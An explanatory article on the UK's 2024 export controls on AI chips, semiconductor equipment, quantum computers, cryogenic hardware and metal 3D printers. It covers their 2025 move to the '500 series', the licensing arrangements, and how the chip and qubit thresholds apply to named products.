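# The UK's 2024 export controls on semiconductor equipment, quantum computers and advanced chips

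## What the 2024 Regulations changed and why

*The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a piece of UK secondary legislation, took effect on 1 April 2024. Since then, anyone exporting certain advanced chips, chipmaking tools, quantum computers, cryogenic equipment or metal 3D printers has needed a government licence, whatever the destination. All of these are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. Most British controls on such items copy lists that the UK agrees with other states, but the UK wrote these into its own law because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that would normally have agreed them, had not done so. Several allied governments did much the same.

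### How UK export control works

The Export Control Act 2002 gives the Secretary of State the power to control exports of certain categories of goods. One category covers goods capable of having a "relevant consequence", which includes an adverse effect on the national security of the UK or of a friendly state. Officials relied on this category for the new controls, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which went to Parliament with the Regulations.

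Schedule 2 of the Export Control Order 2008 lists military goods, and Schedule 3 lists dual-use items that the UK controls on its own initiative. Annex I of Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit and now calls the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, is a much longer list of dual-use items. It mostly reproduces what the international export control groups have agreed.

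The 2008 Order covers the whole UK, but the assimilated regulation covers only Great Britain. This is because the EU's current dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit Windsor Framework.

Each list consists of control entries, which are numbered items, usually with technical thresholds. Exporting a product that meets an entry's description requires a licence from the government's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). Exports include emailing a design file abroad and, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, describing controlled technology over the phone. An unlisted item can also need a licence if the exporter knows that it is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Exporting without a required licence is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, though most cases end in a financial settlement with the tax authority,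 HMRC, according to *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, a guide for exporters by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

### Routine updates and three new entries

The Secretary of State made the Regulations on 7 March 2024 and laid them before Parliament on 11 March, three weeks before they came into force. Many of the changes were routine. *NTE 2024/04* (2024), the Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters of 12 March, separates these from the new national controls. The routine changes carried over what the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other groups, which deal with chemical and biological, nuclear and missile technology, had agreed by December 2023. For example, the Regulations raised several frequency limits for microwave electronics from 90 to 110 gigahertz and added the toxin neosaxitoxin to the list of biological agents.

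The new controls were three entries in Schedule 3 of the 2008 Order: PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015. Each prohibits unlicensed export "to any destination", so shipments to a French university and to a Chinese chip factory both needed a licence.

PL9013, the electronics entry, is the longest. It covers powerful processors of the kind AI developers use, etching tools, masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and electron microscopes that can image a finished chip. It also covers much of the hardware around a quantum computer: refrigerators that cool to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero, chips and amplifiers that work in extreme cold, and unusually pure forms of silicon and germanium.

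PL9014 covers quantum computers above a sliding scale of size and accuracy, and the parts specially designed to hold, control and measure their qubits. It excludes quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems by a different method. PL9014 also covers ordinary computers that contain a processor listed in PL9013, since otherwise an exporter could avoid the chip control by shipping the chip inside a server.

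PL9015, for materials processing, has little to do with computing. Its first part deals with machines that build metal components layer by layer. A printer falls within it only if it has all of four features:

- a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc that fuses the metal;
- a build chamber with inert gas or a vacuum of 100 pascals or less;
- a sensor that watches the build as it happens, which may be a camera with its peak response between 380 and 14,000 nanometres (visible light to thermal infrared), a pyrometer for temperatures above 1,000°C, or a radiometer or spectrometer with its peak response between 380 and 3,000 nanometres;
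- a closed-loop control system, which uses the sensor's readings to change the beam, the build path or the machine's settings during the build.

The last two conditions narrow the entry most. They exclude machines that only record the melting metal for later inspection. They also exclude machines whose camera views the whole build from a fixed mount, because the technical notes require the sensor's field of view to move with the beam. That leaves printers that correct their own faults as they print. The department gave no reason specific to printers, but it was presumably worried that such machines make consistent parts for engines or missiles with less trial and error. The entry also covers specially designed components, and software and technology for developing or producing the printers, but not technology used only to operate them.

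The other part of PL9015 covers only know-how, not coated parts. It applies to technology for developing or producing coatings that protect ceramic matrix composites from corrosion and work above 1,100°C. These composites are ceramics with a reinforcement, often fibres, running through them, and engine makers use them in the hottest sections of jet engines.

### The stated reasons and the Wassenaar deadlock

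In the memorandum, the Department for Business and Trade said that the new controls were for national security and that the UK and "a number of like-minded countries" had committed to implement them. It did not name the countries, but Hogan Lovells pointed to France, whose controls on semiconductor and quantum technology came into force on 1 March 2024, and to Spain and the Netherlands, which had acted in 2023. In the *Explanatory Note* at the end of the Regulations, the government wrote more bluntly that it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system".

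The note does not specify those weaknesses, but the main one is that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common lists of arms and dual-use items, works by consensus. Any member can block a new entry, and Russia is a member. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Western members were trying to keep advanced technology from Russia but needed its consent for every addition to the lists. Squire Patton Boggs describes the group as "effectively stalled" on new dual-use listings since 2022, which pushed both the UK and the EU towards lists of their own.

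"Deadlock" needs some qualification, because the Arrangement still worked for at least some purposes. Its members agreed the edits that the UK adopted in 2024. They also took decisions in 2025 that the European Commission has since added to the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (September 2026). But the Arrangement had not produced controls on the chip and quantum items when the UK and its partners wanted them.

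When the UK acts outside Wassenaar, no opponent can veto its controls, but a national control only works if the other suppliers adopt it too. If the UK alone restricted dilution refrigerators, a buyer could order one from Finland. The shared commitment is therefore the stronger part of the government's case. On security, the department wrote only that the technologies "could present a threat" to national security. It did not say what a hostile state might do with them or which states it had in mind.

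### Consultation and impact

The department held no formal consultation, citing the significance of the threat and the absence of any other policy option that "would achieve the same result". It did not prepare a full impact assessment because it expected a low regulatory impact on business. It left a review clause out of the Regulations, arguing that a review would be disproportionate given "the absence of any discernible economic impact" on business. Instead, officials would monitor complaints and comments sent to the ECJU.

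That is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the same memorandum, in which the department expected "a higher impact on a small number of companies" in the quantum sector. The statements could both be true of the economy as a whole, since a cost that is serious for a few firms can be too small to notice in the national total. But it would be more accurate to call the cost small and concentrated than indiscernible. This was also a reason to consult, because there were few enough affected firms for officials to ask them. The department did offer these companies greater clarity about when they need a licence. It ruled out any relief for small businesses, saying this would undermine the controls.

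The claim that no alternative existed is also weaker than it looks. Even if a serious threat made it necessary to control quantum computers, the government still had to decide where to set the thresholds, which components to include and which countries should have an easier licensing route. The best defence is probably one the department only hinted at, that a domestic consultation could have changed very little if ministers had already agreed the controls with partner governments.

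However, the government had promised in its National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2023 to "work with business to assess the export control regime" and to look at how to extend it to sensitive emerging technologies, including semiconductors. Hogan Lovells, which quotes the promise, notes that the National Quantum Strategy of March 2023 had also named export controls as a way to protect British quantum capabilities. Officials may have spoken to companies informally in the ten months after the semiconductor strategy, which would arguably have kept the promise.

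Parliament did not have to vote on the Regulations because they followed the negative procedure, under which an instrument stands unless either House rejects it. The department wrote "None" under the heading "matters of special interest to Parliament".

The department's account of the impact omits the Regulations' side effect on investment. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires ministerial clearance for certain investments in sensitive sectors, one of which is based on the export control lists. Hogan Lovells explains that by lengthening the lists, the Regulations widened the range of deals that need clearance before they close. For a young quantum company that depends on investment rounds, this could matter as much as the need for an export licence.

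### Licences for the new items

The burden a control places on an exporter depends largely on the kind of licence available. A standard individual licence covers particular items going from one exporter to one recipient, and the ECJU assesses each application on its merits. An open individual licence also covers one exporter but allows repeated shipments of specified goods to specified destinations. In 2024 Hogan Lovells estimated the wait for a decision on an application at around two months. An open general export licence (OGEL) is a standing permission with fixed terms that any exporter may use after registering, without a case-by-case assessment.

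The government eased the new controls for friendly destinations before they took effect. On 26 March 2024 it revised an open general export licence (OGEL) that had covered only Annex I items going to the EU, Iceland and the Channel Islands. The new version added the newly controlled items and extended the destinations to the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), according to MoFo's *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. It was available from 1 April, the day the controls took effect. Its title was misleading because it still referred only to EU member states.

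The department somewhat overstated the burden when it wrote in the memorandum that quantum companies would need to apply for a licence before exporting. For sales to most of the UK's closest partners, they needed only to register, keep records and follow the OGEL's conditions. The burden was heavier for sales to places outside the OGEL, which included South Korea and Singapore as well as China.

### The move to the 500 series

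PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015 lasted less than two years. Amending regulations, covered in *NTE 2025/13* (2025), changed the wording of the chip entry from 20 May 2025. On 16 December 2025, further regulations deleted all three entries from the 2008 Order and put replacements into Annex I of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. The replacements are called the "500 series" because their numbers are in the 500s.

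The EU had adopted similar controls, which came into force on 15 November 2025 and applied directly in Northern Ireland. The 2008 Order also applied there, so for about a month exporters in Northern Ireland faced both UK and EU controls on the same kinds of goods. Moving the British entries to Annex I of the assimilated regulation, which applies only in Great Britain, left Northern Ireland with the EU controls and Great Britain with matching ones. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) states that the move was meant to align with the EU without duplicating controls in Northern Ireland.

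The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) matched the old entries to the new ones as follows.

| Item | 2024 entry | 500 series entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for use at cryogenic temperatures | PL9013.a.1 | 3A501.a.15 |
| Dry etching equipment | PL9013.a.2 | 3B501.k |
| Scanning electron microscopes | PL9013.a.3 | 3B503 |
| Advanced chips | PL9013.a.4 | 3A501.a.16 |
| Parametric signal amplifiers | PL9013.a.5 | 3A501.b.13 |
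| Cryogenic cooling systems | PL9013.a.6 | 3A504 |
| Extreme ultraviolet masks and reticles | PL9013.a.7 | 3B501.l |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | PL9013.a.8 | 3B504 |
| Isotopically pure silicon and germanium materials | PL9013.b.1 to b.3 | 3C507 to 3C509 |
| Software that extracts chip layouts from images | PL9013.c.3 | 3D507 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | PL9013.d.2 | 3E505 |
| Quantum computers | PL9014.a.1 | 4A506 |
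| Computers containing advanced chips | PL9014.a.2 | 4A507 |
| Metal 3D printers | PL9015.a.1 | 2B510 |
| Technology for ceramic coatings | PL9015.d.2 | 2E503 |

The same regulations also added items with no 2024 predecessor, including lithography and deposition tools. Parliament again used the negative procedure. Its Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the legal quality of instruments rather than the merits of the policy, considered this one on 10 December 2025, according to the UK Parliament's official record of its passage, *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025*.

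### The consolidated licence of 2026

On 25 June 2026 the ECJU introduced a standing licence, the *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026). It combines the 2024 OGEL with GEA001, an older authorisation inherited from EU law, and adds South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and several British Overseas Territories to the permitted destinations. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the ECJU chose these additions after a review showed it had consistently approved exports to them, and expected the change to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year.

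The OGEL of 2024 needed special wording to cover the PL entries because they sat outside Annex I. The move to the 500 series brought the entries into Annex I, and the 2026 licence covers everything in that annex apart from stated exclusions. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* lists the exclusions for particular destinations. They concern items such as body armour, protective suits and intrusion software, and none is a 500 series entry. The licence also has a general exclusion for anything in Annex IIg of the assimilated regulation, so an exporter in Great Britain has to check a 500 series item against that annex before relying on the licence. Subject to that check, a British firm can now send a controlled quantum computer to Seoul by registering to use the licence.

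The licence's terms are binding but not onerous. An exporter must register before first use, put the licence reference on the customs declaration for physical goods, keep records for at least four years and accept audits. The licence does not apply if the exporter knows or has been told of a prohibited end use, or has unresolved grounds for suspecting one. An exporter also may not use it to send goods through a permitted country, without processing there, to a final destination that the licence does not cover, unless another licence allows the onward journey.

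The licence covers exports from Northern Ireland as well as Great Britain. Its text cites the EU regulation as the legal basis for Northern Ireland and has a separate set of exclusions for exports from there. Squire Patton Boggs tells exporters that the licence authorises exports from Great Britain only, but the licence text is a better authority than the firm's guidance.

The terms of June 2026 may already have changed, as the government's index of *Notices to exporters* includes one of 14 October 2026 on the "expansion of military and dual-use open general export licences". The ECJU is retiring the two older licences. Regulations that ministers laid before Parliament on 3 November, which take effect on 1 December 2026, revoke GEA001 in Great Britain, and the ECJU will revoke the OGEL for EU member states. Existing users may rely on either licence until 1 April 2027, according to the official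 notice reproduced in *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) on the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions. The November regulations also update the controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, about two months after the European Commission announced changes to the EU list in the same fields.

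## Chipmaking tools and AI chips

PL9013 covers only part of what a modern chip factory needs. Its chipmaking items mostly concern the newest kind of transistor, the masks for the most advanced lithography, and equipment for copying a finished chip. It also contains the control on AI chips. A 2025 rewording changed which of these chips need a licence, partly by changing how exporters count bits.

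### Tools and know-how for new transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate turns a current through a channel on or off. As channels shrink, more current leaks through when the switch is off. To reduce this leakage, manufacturers have wrapped the gate around more of the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. The channel is usually a stack of silicon sheets, each a few nanometres thick.

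To make the stack, a manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium from between the silicon sheets. This requires isotropic dry etching, in which a gas or plasma removes material in every direction, including sideways. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* control an isotropic etching tool if it can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, measured on material with 30% germanium or more. At that ratio, clearing 50 nanometres of silicon-germanium removes at most half a nanometre of silicon, while a much less selective tool would damage the sheets.

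Anisotropic etching cuts mainly in one direction, usually straight down, to make deep, narrow holes and trenches. PL9013 covers an anisotropic tool only if it has all of these:

- a radio-frequency power source with at least one pulsed output, which can switch the plasma on and off in bursts;
- a gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds, so that the tool can change gases between steps;
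- an electrostatic chuck (the plate that holds the wafer) with at least 20 zones whose temperature the operator can set separately.

A tool with these features can remove material evenly across the wafer in very thin, repeated steps. The government's notes give the example of atomic layer etching, which removes roughly one layer of atoms per cycle. The law also controls software specially designed to run etching tools, but not such software for the other equipment in PL9013.

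The Regulations also control the know-how for developing or producing gate-all-around chips. This includes process recipes (the conditions and settings for a particular manufacturing step) but not the know-how for qualifying or maintaining tools. There is no size or performance threshold, so the control applies to know-how for a company's experimental nanowire device as well as for a leading-edge processor. UK controls on technology do exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Design software for these chips was already under an international control, according to the UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which gives the law as of 16 December 2025 and marks the software's entry as a Wassenaar one.

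The control on know-how has an exemption for process design kits, the software that a chip manufacturer gives its customers so that their designs follow the rules of its production line. A British company that designs chips for a factory in Taiwan or South Korea needs the factory's kit, and may need to share it with engineers abroad. In 2024 the exemption covered all such kits.

The exemption for kits has been narrower since December 2025. Under 3E505, the replacement entry for gate-all-around know-how, a kit is exempt only if it has no libraries "implementing functions or technologies" for items in 3A001 or 3A501. Libraries are collections of ready-made circuit blocks, and 3A501 now contains the AI chip control, so a kit with blocks for an AI processor may need a licence. The matching note for other chip technology, in 3E001, refers only to 3A001, so a kit for an older type of transistor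 could keep its exemption while a gate-all-around kit with similar blocks loses it. The Export Control Joint Unit listed 3E505 among the entries it had "moved" and did not mention the change.

### Masks, microscopes and the additions of 2025

Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto a wafer with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which almost every material absorbs, so the mask that carries the pattern is a mirror made of layers of molybdenum and silicon. Older entries already covered the blank mirrors, and finished masks for controlled chips. PL9013 added EUV masks for all other chips, such as ordinary phone processors, again with no performance threshold.

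The microscope control targets reverse engineering. To recover the design of a finished chip, an engineer strips it layer by layer, photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope and joins the pictures into a map. PL9013 covers microscopes that are designed for imaging chips and meet seven conditions, most of which concern how well the pictures fit together. For example, the stage must place the sample to within 30 nanometres, each image must have more than 200 million pixels, and neighbouring images must join with an overlap of less than 50 nanometres. The microscope must also accelerate its electrons with more than 21 kilovolts.

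Few general-purpose laboratory microscopes are likely to meet all seven. The entry also excludes microscopes designed to take a chip factory's standard wafer carriers. Manufacturers use these microscopes to inspect their own production. A related control covers the software that turns the images into a layout file or a list of the circuit's connections. The government gave no reason for these two controls, but an adversary could use such equipment to copy a commercial chip or study one from a captured weapon.

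The regulations of December 2025 extended the controls to more of the steps around etching. They added tools that grow silicon and silicon-germanium layers at below 685°C after cleaning the wafer in a separate chamber. Manufacturers use these tools to make the stack that an isotropic etcher later hollows out. The regulations also added many deposition tools, including machines that lay down tungsten, cobalt or ruthenium for a chip's finest wiring and contacts, as well as some lithography machines and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks.

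### The AI chip entry in 2024

In April 2024 a chip fell under PL9013.a.4 if it met two criteria, one of which was a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. In the Regulations' example, a chip has two processors that can each perform 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. Multiplying by bit length makes chips with different number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

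The other test was whether a chip could transfer data at 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from chips other than volatile memory. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the processors idle.

To calculate a chip's score, exporters had to use the highest rate the maker advertised and whichever number format gave the highest score. The score excluded gains from sparsity, a zero-skipping technique that chipmakers often use to double their headline figures. The bit length was that of the longest input or output. The entry also covered analogue chips, which exporters had to score as if they worked with 8 bits.

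### The rewording of May 2025

The government changed these tests through *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), dated 20 May, has the new wording:

- The transfer-rate test is gone.
- The bit length is now that of the longest input to a multiplication, whatever the length of the output.
- The entry covers only digital processors, which leaves out purely analogue chips.
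- Exporters count multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. AI models consist largely of these.

The new formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can usually take the figure straight from a datasheet. *Directive Unlisted Category AI Chips as of 14 July 2025* (2025), from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), uses the same formula, so an exporter working in both countries can calculate the score once. The threshold stayed at 6,000, and the move to 3A501.a.16 in December 2025 did not change the tests again.

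A note in the new wording contains an arithmetic mistake. It gives 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones as examples of performance that reaches the 6,000 threshold. The first figure is right, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, so the second should be 375 trillion. The main American entry for such chips starts at 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so the drafters presumably adapted an American example and updated only half of it. The mistake was still there in December 2025. The example suggests that a chip performing between 300 and 375 trillion 16-bit operations per second is controlled, but the formula puts it below the threshold. The formula is the better guide because the example only illustrates it, but an exporter of such a chip would be wise to ask the ECJU.

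### Which chips changed status

The table applies both versions to five products, using their makers' published figures. The 2024 scores are minimums because some chips would score higher in other number formats. Transfer rates cover the links between processors and the standard connection to the rest of the computer.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Minimum TPP, 2024 text | Controlled in April 2024? | TPP, 2025 text | Controlled since May 2025? |
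|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 664 | 9,984 | Yes | 4,992 | No |
| NVIDIA H100 | about 990 | about 1,030 | about 31,700 | Yes | about 15,800 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H800 | about 990 | about 530 | about 31,700 | No | about 15,800 | Yes |
| Graphcore Bow | 350 | about 380 | 5,600 | No | 5,600 | No |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | about 420 | about 130 | about 6,700 | No | about 6,700 | Yes |

The A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, stopped being controlled because of the bit-counting rule. NVIDIA rates it at 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit ones, both without sparsity. Either figure gives a TPP of 4,992 if the exporter counts only the bits in the inputs. But the 2024 text counted outputs, and the A100 can add up its 16-bit products in 32 bits at full speed, so its TPP was at least 312 × 32 = 9,984. Counting the multiplications at 16 bits and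 only the additions at 32 would still have given 7,488.

The H800 became controlled because the transfer-rate test was removed. NVIDIA made the chip for the Chinese market by slowing the H100's links to other chips, so that it would pass an American rule with the same limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The United States dropped that limit in autumn 2023, and the UK made the same change the following spring. The limit was a poor test of whether a chip is suitable for AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

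The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gamers. NVIDIA advertises it at 3,352 trillion operations per second for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving that to remove sparsity and multiplying by the bit length, 4, gives about 6,700. The card's slow connections kept it outside the 2024 text, but the current entry has no exception for consumer products. A shop that posts one to a customer abroad therefore needs a licence or must register to use a standing licence. The government probably did not intend to control the card, and a fixed threshold will cover more consumer products as they get faster.

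Bow, the best-known British AI chip, falls outside both versions of the control. Its designer, Graphcore, is a Bristol company that the Japanese group SoftBank bought in 2024. Bow performs 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 5,600, about 7% below the threshold. Its links were also too slow for the 2024 version to apply. Both Bow and the A100 fall in the range where following the mistaken example would give the opposite result.

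In *NTE 2025/13*, the ECJU called the changes "administrative amendments to the technical parameters". That could be a fair description of the bit-counting change if officials had always meant to count only inputs, but not of dropping the transfer-rate test, which put new products under control. The ECJU had stated its purpose more clearly in an advance notice of 12 March 2025, which the trade-support organisation Chamber International reproduced as *NTE 2025/06* (2025). It said the entry was aimed at the chips "most suitable for AI training". The new test serves that aim better because a maker can no longer escape the control by slowing a chip's links.

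A chip that scores below 6,000 may still be controlled under an older entry, 3A001.a.9, which covers "neural network integrated circuits" but has no threshold or definition. Read literally, it could cover Bow and many phone processors. It probably refers to something narrower, because the related entry for "neural computers" covers only machines whose hardware imitates neurons and can change its own connections. In the December 2025 list, the government included a cross-reference from 3A001.a.9 to the new AI chip entry but did not explain what the older entry means.

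### Computers that contain AI chips

The control on computers, PL9014.a.2 (now 4A507), applies even if only one of the chips inside is controlled, and it also covers circuit boards and components. A workstation with a single H100 is therefore controlled. The TPP of separate chips is not added together, however, so a server with eight A100s is outside the entry even though its combined TPP is almost 40,000.

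That server might still need a licence under 4A003, an older control on powerful computers, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each A100 can do 19.5 trillion such operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 0.9 for a "vector processor" and by 0.3 for any other kind, so eight linked A100s score either 140 or 47 against a threshold of 70. Whether the server exceeds the threshold therefore depends on a technical classification that has little to do with AI, since developers mostly train models with 16-bit or shorter numbers. The older control doesn't count that arithmetic, so it could not do the job of the new one.

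The law controls technology for developing and producing the chips. For computers that contain them, it also controls technology for "use", which includes installation, operation and repair. A British company that sends unpublished instructions for installing an H100 server to a customer in India may need a licence for the instructions as well as the server. The control covers only information required for the controlled level of performance, so it should exclude most routine support.

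### What the control can achieve

Britain has no factory that makes chips this advanced. The H100 and Bow are made in Taiwan, so a UK licence requirement cannot stop China from buying such chips there. The Department for Business and Trade singled out quantum companies in its memorandum and seems to have expected little effect on chip companies.

The control matters more for chips that are already in the country. An H100 that a British data centre bought from a distributor needs a licence to leave, wherever it was made. This applies to a cloud company that moves old servers abroad and to a dealer who resells them. Without the entry, a front company could more easily buy chips in Britain and forward them to a buyer whom other governments had blocked. The protection weakens once a chip has left, because the UK entry does not cover later transfers between foreign countries. After a lawful export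 to Germany, German and American controls and any conditions in the British licence govern where the chip goes next.

The entry also does not stop a foreign company from renting time on an H100 in a British data centre, because the chip stays in the UK and the customer receives no design for it. Remote access may be all the customer needs to train a model.

The UK has most to control in chip designs, because British companies design many more chips than British factories make. The law treats a layout file as technology for developing or producing the chip. If Graphcore designed a successor to Bow with a TPP above 6,000, it would need permission to send the design to a Taiwanese manufacturer. The standing licences of 2024 and June 2026 did not cover Taiwan, so the company would have to apply for an individual or open individual licence before production could begin. An older entry, 3E002,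 already covered designs for some powerful processor cores, but the new control covers complete AI chips.

The first licence a British designer needs may be for sending a design to its own manufacturer. The ECJU would have little reason to refuse, because Taiwanese factories already make more advanced chips than any British company has designed. But waiting for its decision could delay production.

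## Quantum computers, and how industry and researchers responded

The main control on quantum computers, in PL9014 (now 4A506), depends on how many qubits a machine has and how often its basic two-qubit operation goes wrong.

### The eight-step scale

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of the two. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so a large quantum computer could do some calculations that no ordinary computer could feasibly do. A physical qubit is the object that holds the information, such as a charged atom in an electric field or a tiny superconducting circuit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so developers group many of them into one more reliable "logical" qubit, but the law counts only physical qubits.

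A controlled-NOT (C-NOT) operation flips one qubit if another is in state 1. Together with operations on single qubits, it is enough to build any quantum program. The C-NOT error is the operation's average error rate on neighbouring physical qubits. In *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the limit on this error loosens as machines get bigger:

| Physical qubits | A licence is needed if the C-NOT error is |
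|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

Small differences in error rate matter because a program may need thousands of operations. A program with 5,000 C-NOTs has about a 61% chance of finishing without a C-NOT error if the error rate per C-NOT is 0.01%, but less than a 1% chance if it is 0.1%.

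A qubit counts only if it is "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". Fully controlled means that the operator can calibrate the qubit, set its starting state, perform operations on it and read the result. Connected means that the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of working qubits. Qubits linked only to their neighbours still qualify if the chip can pass information along the row. Working means that the qubit performs to the system's own accuracy specification.

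The scale excludes annealing machines, which settle gradually towards a good solution instead of running a sequence of operations. The Canadian company D-Wave sells one with more than 4,400 qubits. Annealing machines cannot run the known quantum algorithm for breaking public-key encryption, which is probably why the drafters excluded them.

### Where real machines fall

The table below places four machines on the scale using their makers' figures.

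| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit at that size | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Helios (2025) | 98 | 0.079% | 0.01% | No |
| Google Willow (figures from October 2025) | 105 | 0.12% | 0.1% | No |
| IBM Heron r3 (2025) | 156 | above 0.1% for most pairs | 0.1% | Probably not |
| IonQ system planned for 2026 | 256 | 0.01% on a prototype | 0.2% | Yes, if it performs as planned |

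Helios is one of the most accurate commercial machines, but it has 98 qubits and would need at least 100 to require a licence at its current error rate. Willow has 105 qubits, but its error rate is too high for it to require a licence. If Google cut that rate by a sixth, Willow would require one as long as at least 100 of its qubits were working.

Companies usually publish the error of whichever two-qubit operation their hardware performs directly, but the legal limit applies to the C-NOT, and building a C-NOT from that operation takes extra steps that add some error. The law also doesn't define "average" as either the mean or the median. IBM reports that 57 of Heron's 176 linked pairs have errors below 0.1%, so the median is above the limit and the mean almost certainly is too. For a machine closer to the limit, a few pairs with high errors could push the mean above it while the median stayed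 below.

A more basic problem with any such scale is that there is "not one view" on how to assess a quantum computer's power, as Duncan Jones of Quantinuum told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Qubit count and C-NOT error leave out speed, the accuracy of reading results and how many qubits link directly. The law treats Helios, in which every qubit can interact with every other, the same as Willow, in which each qubit interacts directly with at most four others.

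### Qubit chips, refrigerators and purified silicon

PL9014 also covers qubit chips and the equipment that controls and measures qubits, but only if the maker specially designed them for a machine on the scale, so it does not cover a chip for a 20-qubit teaching machine. IonQ's planned 256-qubit machine is a more important case for Britain. IonQ reached its record accuracy with technology from Oxford Ionics, a British company it bought in 2025. If engineers in Oxford design the machine's chip, sending the design to colleagues in the United States is a controlled export, although a standing licence is available.

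The software control covers only software for developing or producing the chips and control equipment, not the programs that customers run on a quantum computer. Jones told the committee that Quantinuum's 200 British staff work mainly on software, so much of their work is probably not controlled.

The cryogenic items in PL9013 have their own thresholds and need no connection to a controlled computer:

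- **Refrigerators.** The entry covers systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. That is less power than the beam of a typical laser pointer, but superconducting qubits give off very little heat. The usual machine is a dilution refrigerator, which cools by mixing two isotopes of helium.
- **Pulse tube coolers.** These do the first stage of the cooling. A two-stage model is covered if it can stay below 4 kelvin and remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin or below.
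- **Cryogenic chips.** These are CMOS chips, the ordinary kind of silicon chip, designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below. They can control qubits from inside the refrigerator, which saves running a cable to each one from outside.
- **Amplifiers.** The entry covers very low-noise parametric amplifiers for frequencies between 2 and 15 gigahertz. They boost the faint microwave signals that carry a qubit's result.
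- **Wafer probers.** These test chips at 4.5 kelvin or below while they are still on a wafer at least 100 millimetres wide, so that a manufacturer does not have to cool each chip separately.

Manufacturers' standard refrigerators fall on both sides of the limit. The Finnish company Bluefors, for example, sells one model rated at 400 microwatts and another at 1,000. A laboratory buying the smaller one still has to check its pulse tube, which may be controlled under a separate limit.

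PL9013 also covers silicon and germanium with nearly all of one isotope removed. About 4.7% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose magnetic nucleus disturbs nearby qubits. The entry applies when that share is below 0.08%. Germanium-73 is the unwanted isotope in germanium. The control covers crystals, thin layers and the gases used to grow them. It applies to any quantity, whether or not the material is for quantum use, so it also covers the purified silicon spheres that measurement scientists use to realise the kilogram.

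Most of these items suit superconducting qubits or qubits in silicon. Machines like Helios, which hold charged atoms in a trap, do not need a dilution refrigerator. The scale applies equally to all the technologies, but the controls on supporting equipment affect some more than others.

### The unexplained numbers

*New Scientist* reported in 2024 that the limits baffled quantum researchers. Critics said the rules covered small machines with no practical use and large ones that did not exist, according to Slashdot's *UK Imposes Mysterious Ban On Quantum Computer Exports*, which summarises the article. The magazine then found the same wording in the rules of France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada. When it asked the UK government to explain the reasoning, officials refused, citing national security, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict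 the export*. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* quotes Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, as saying, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers."

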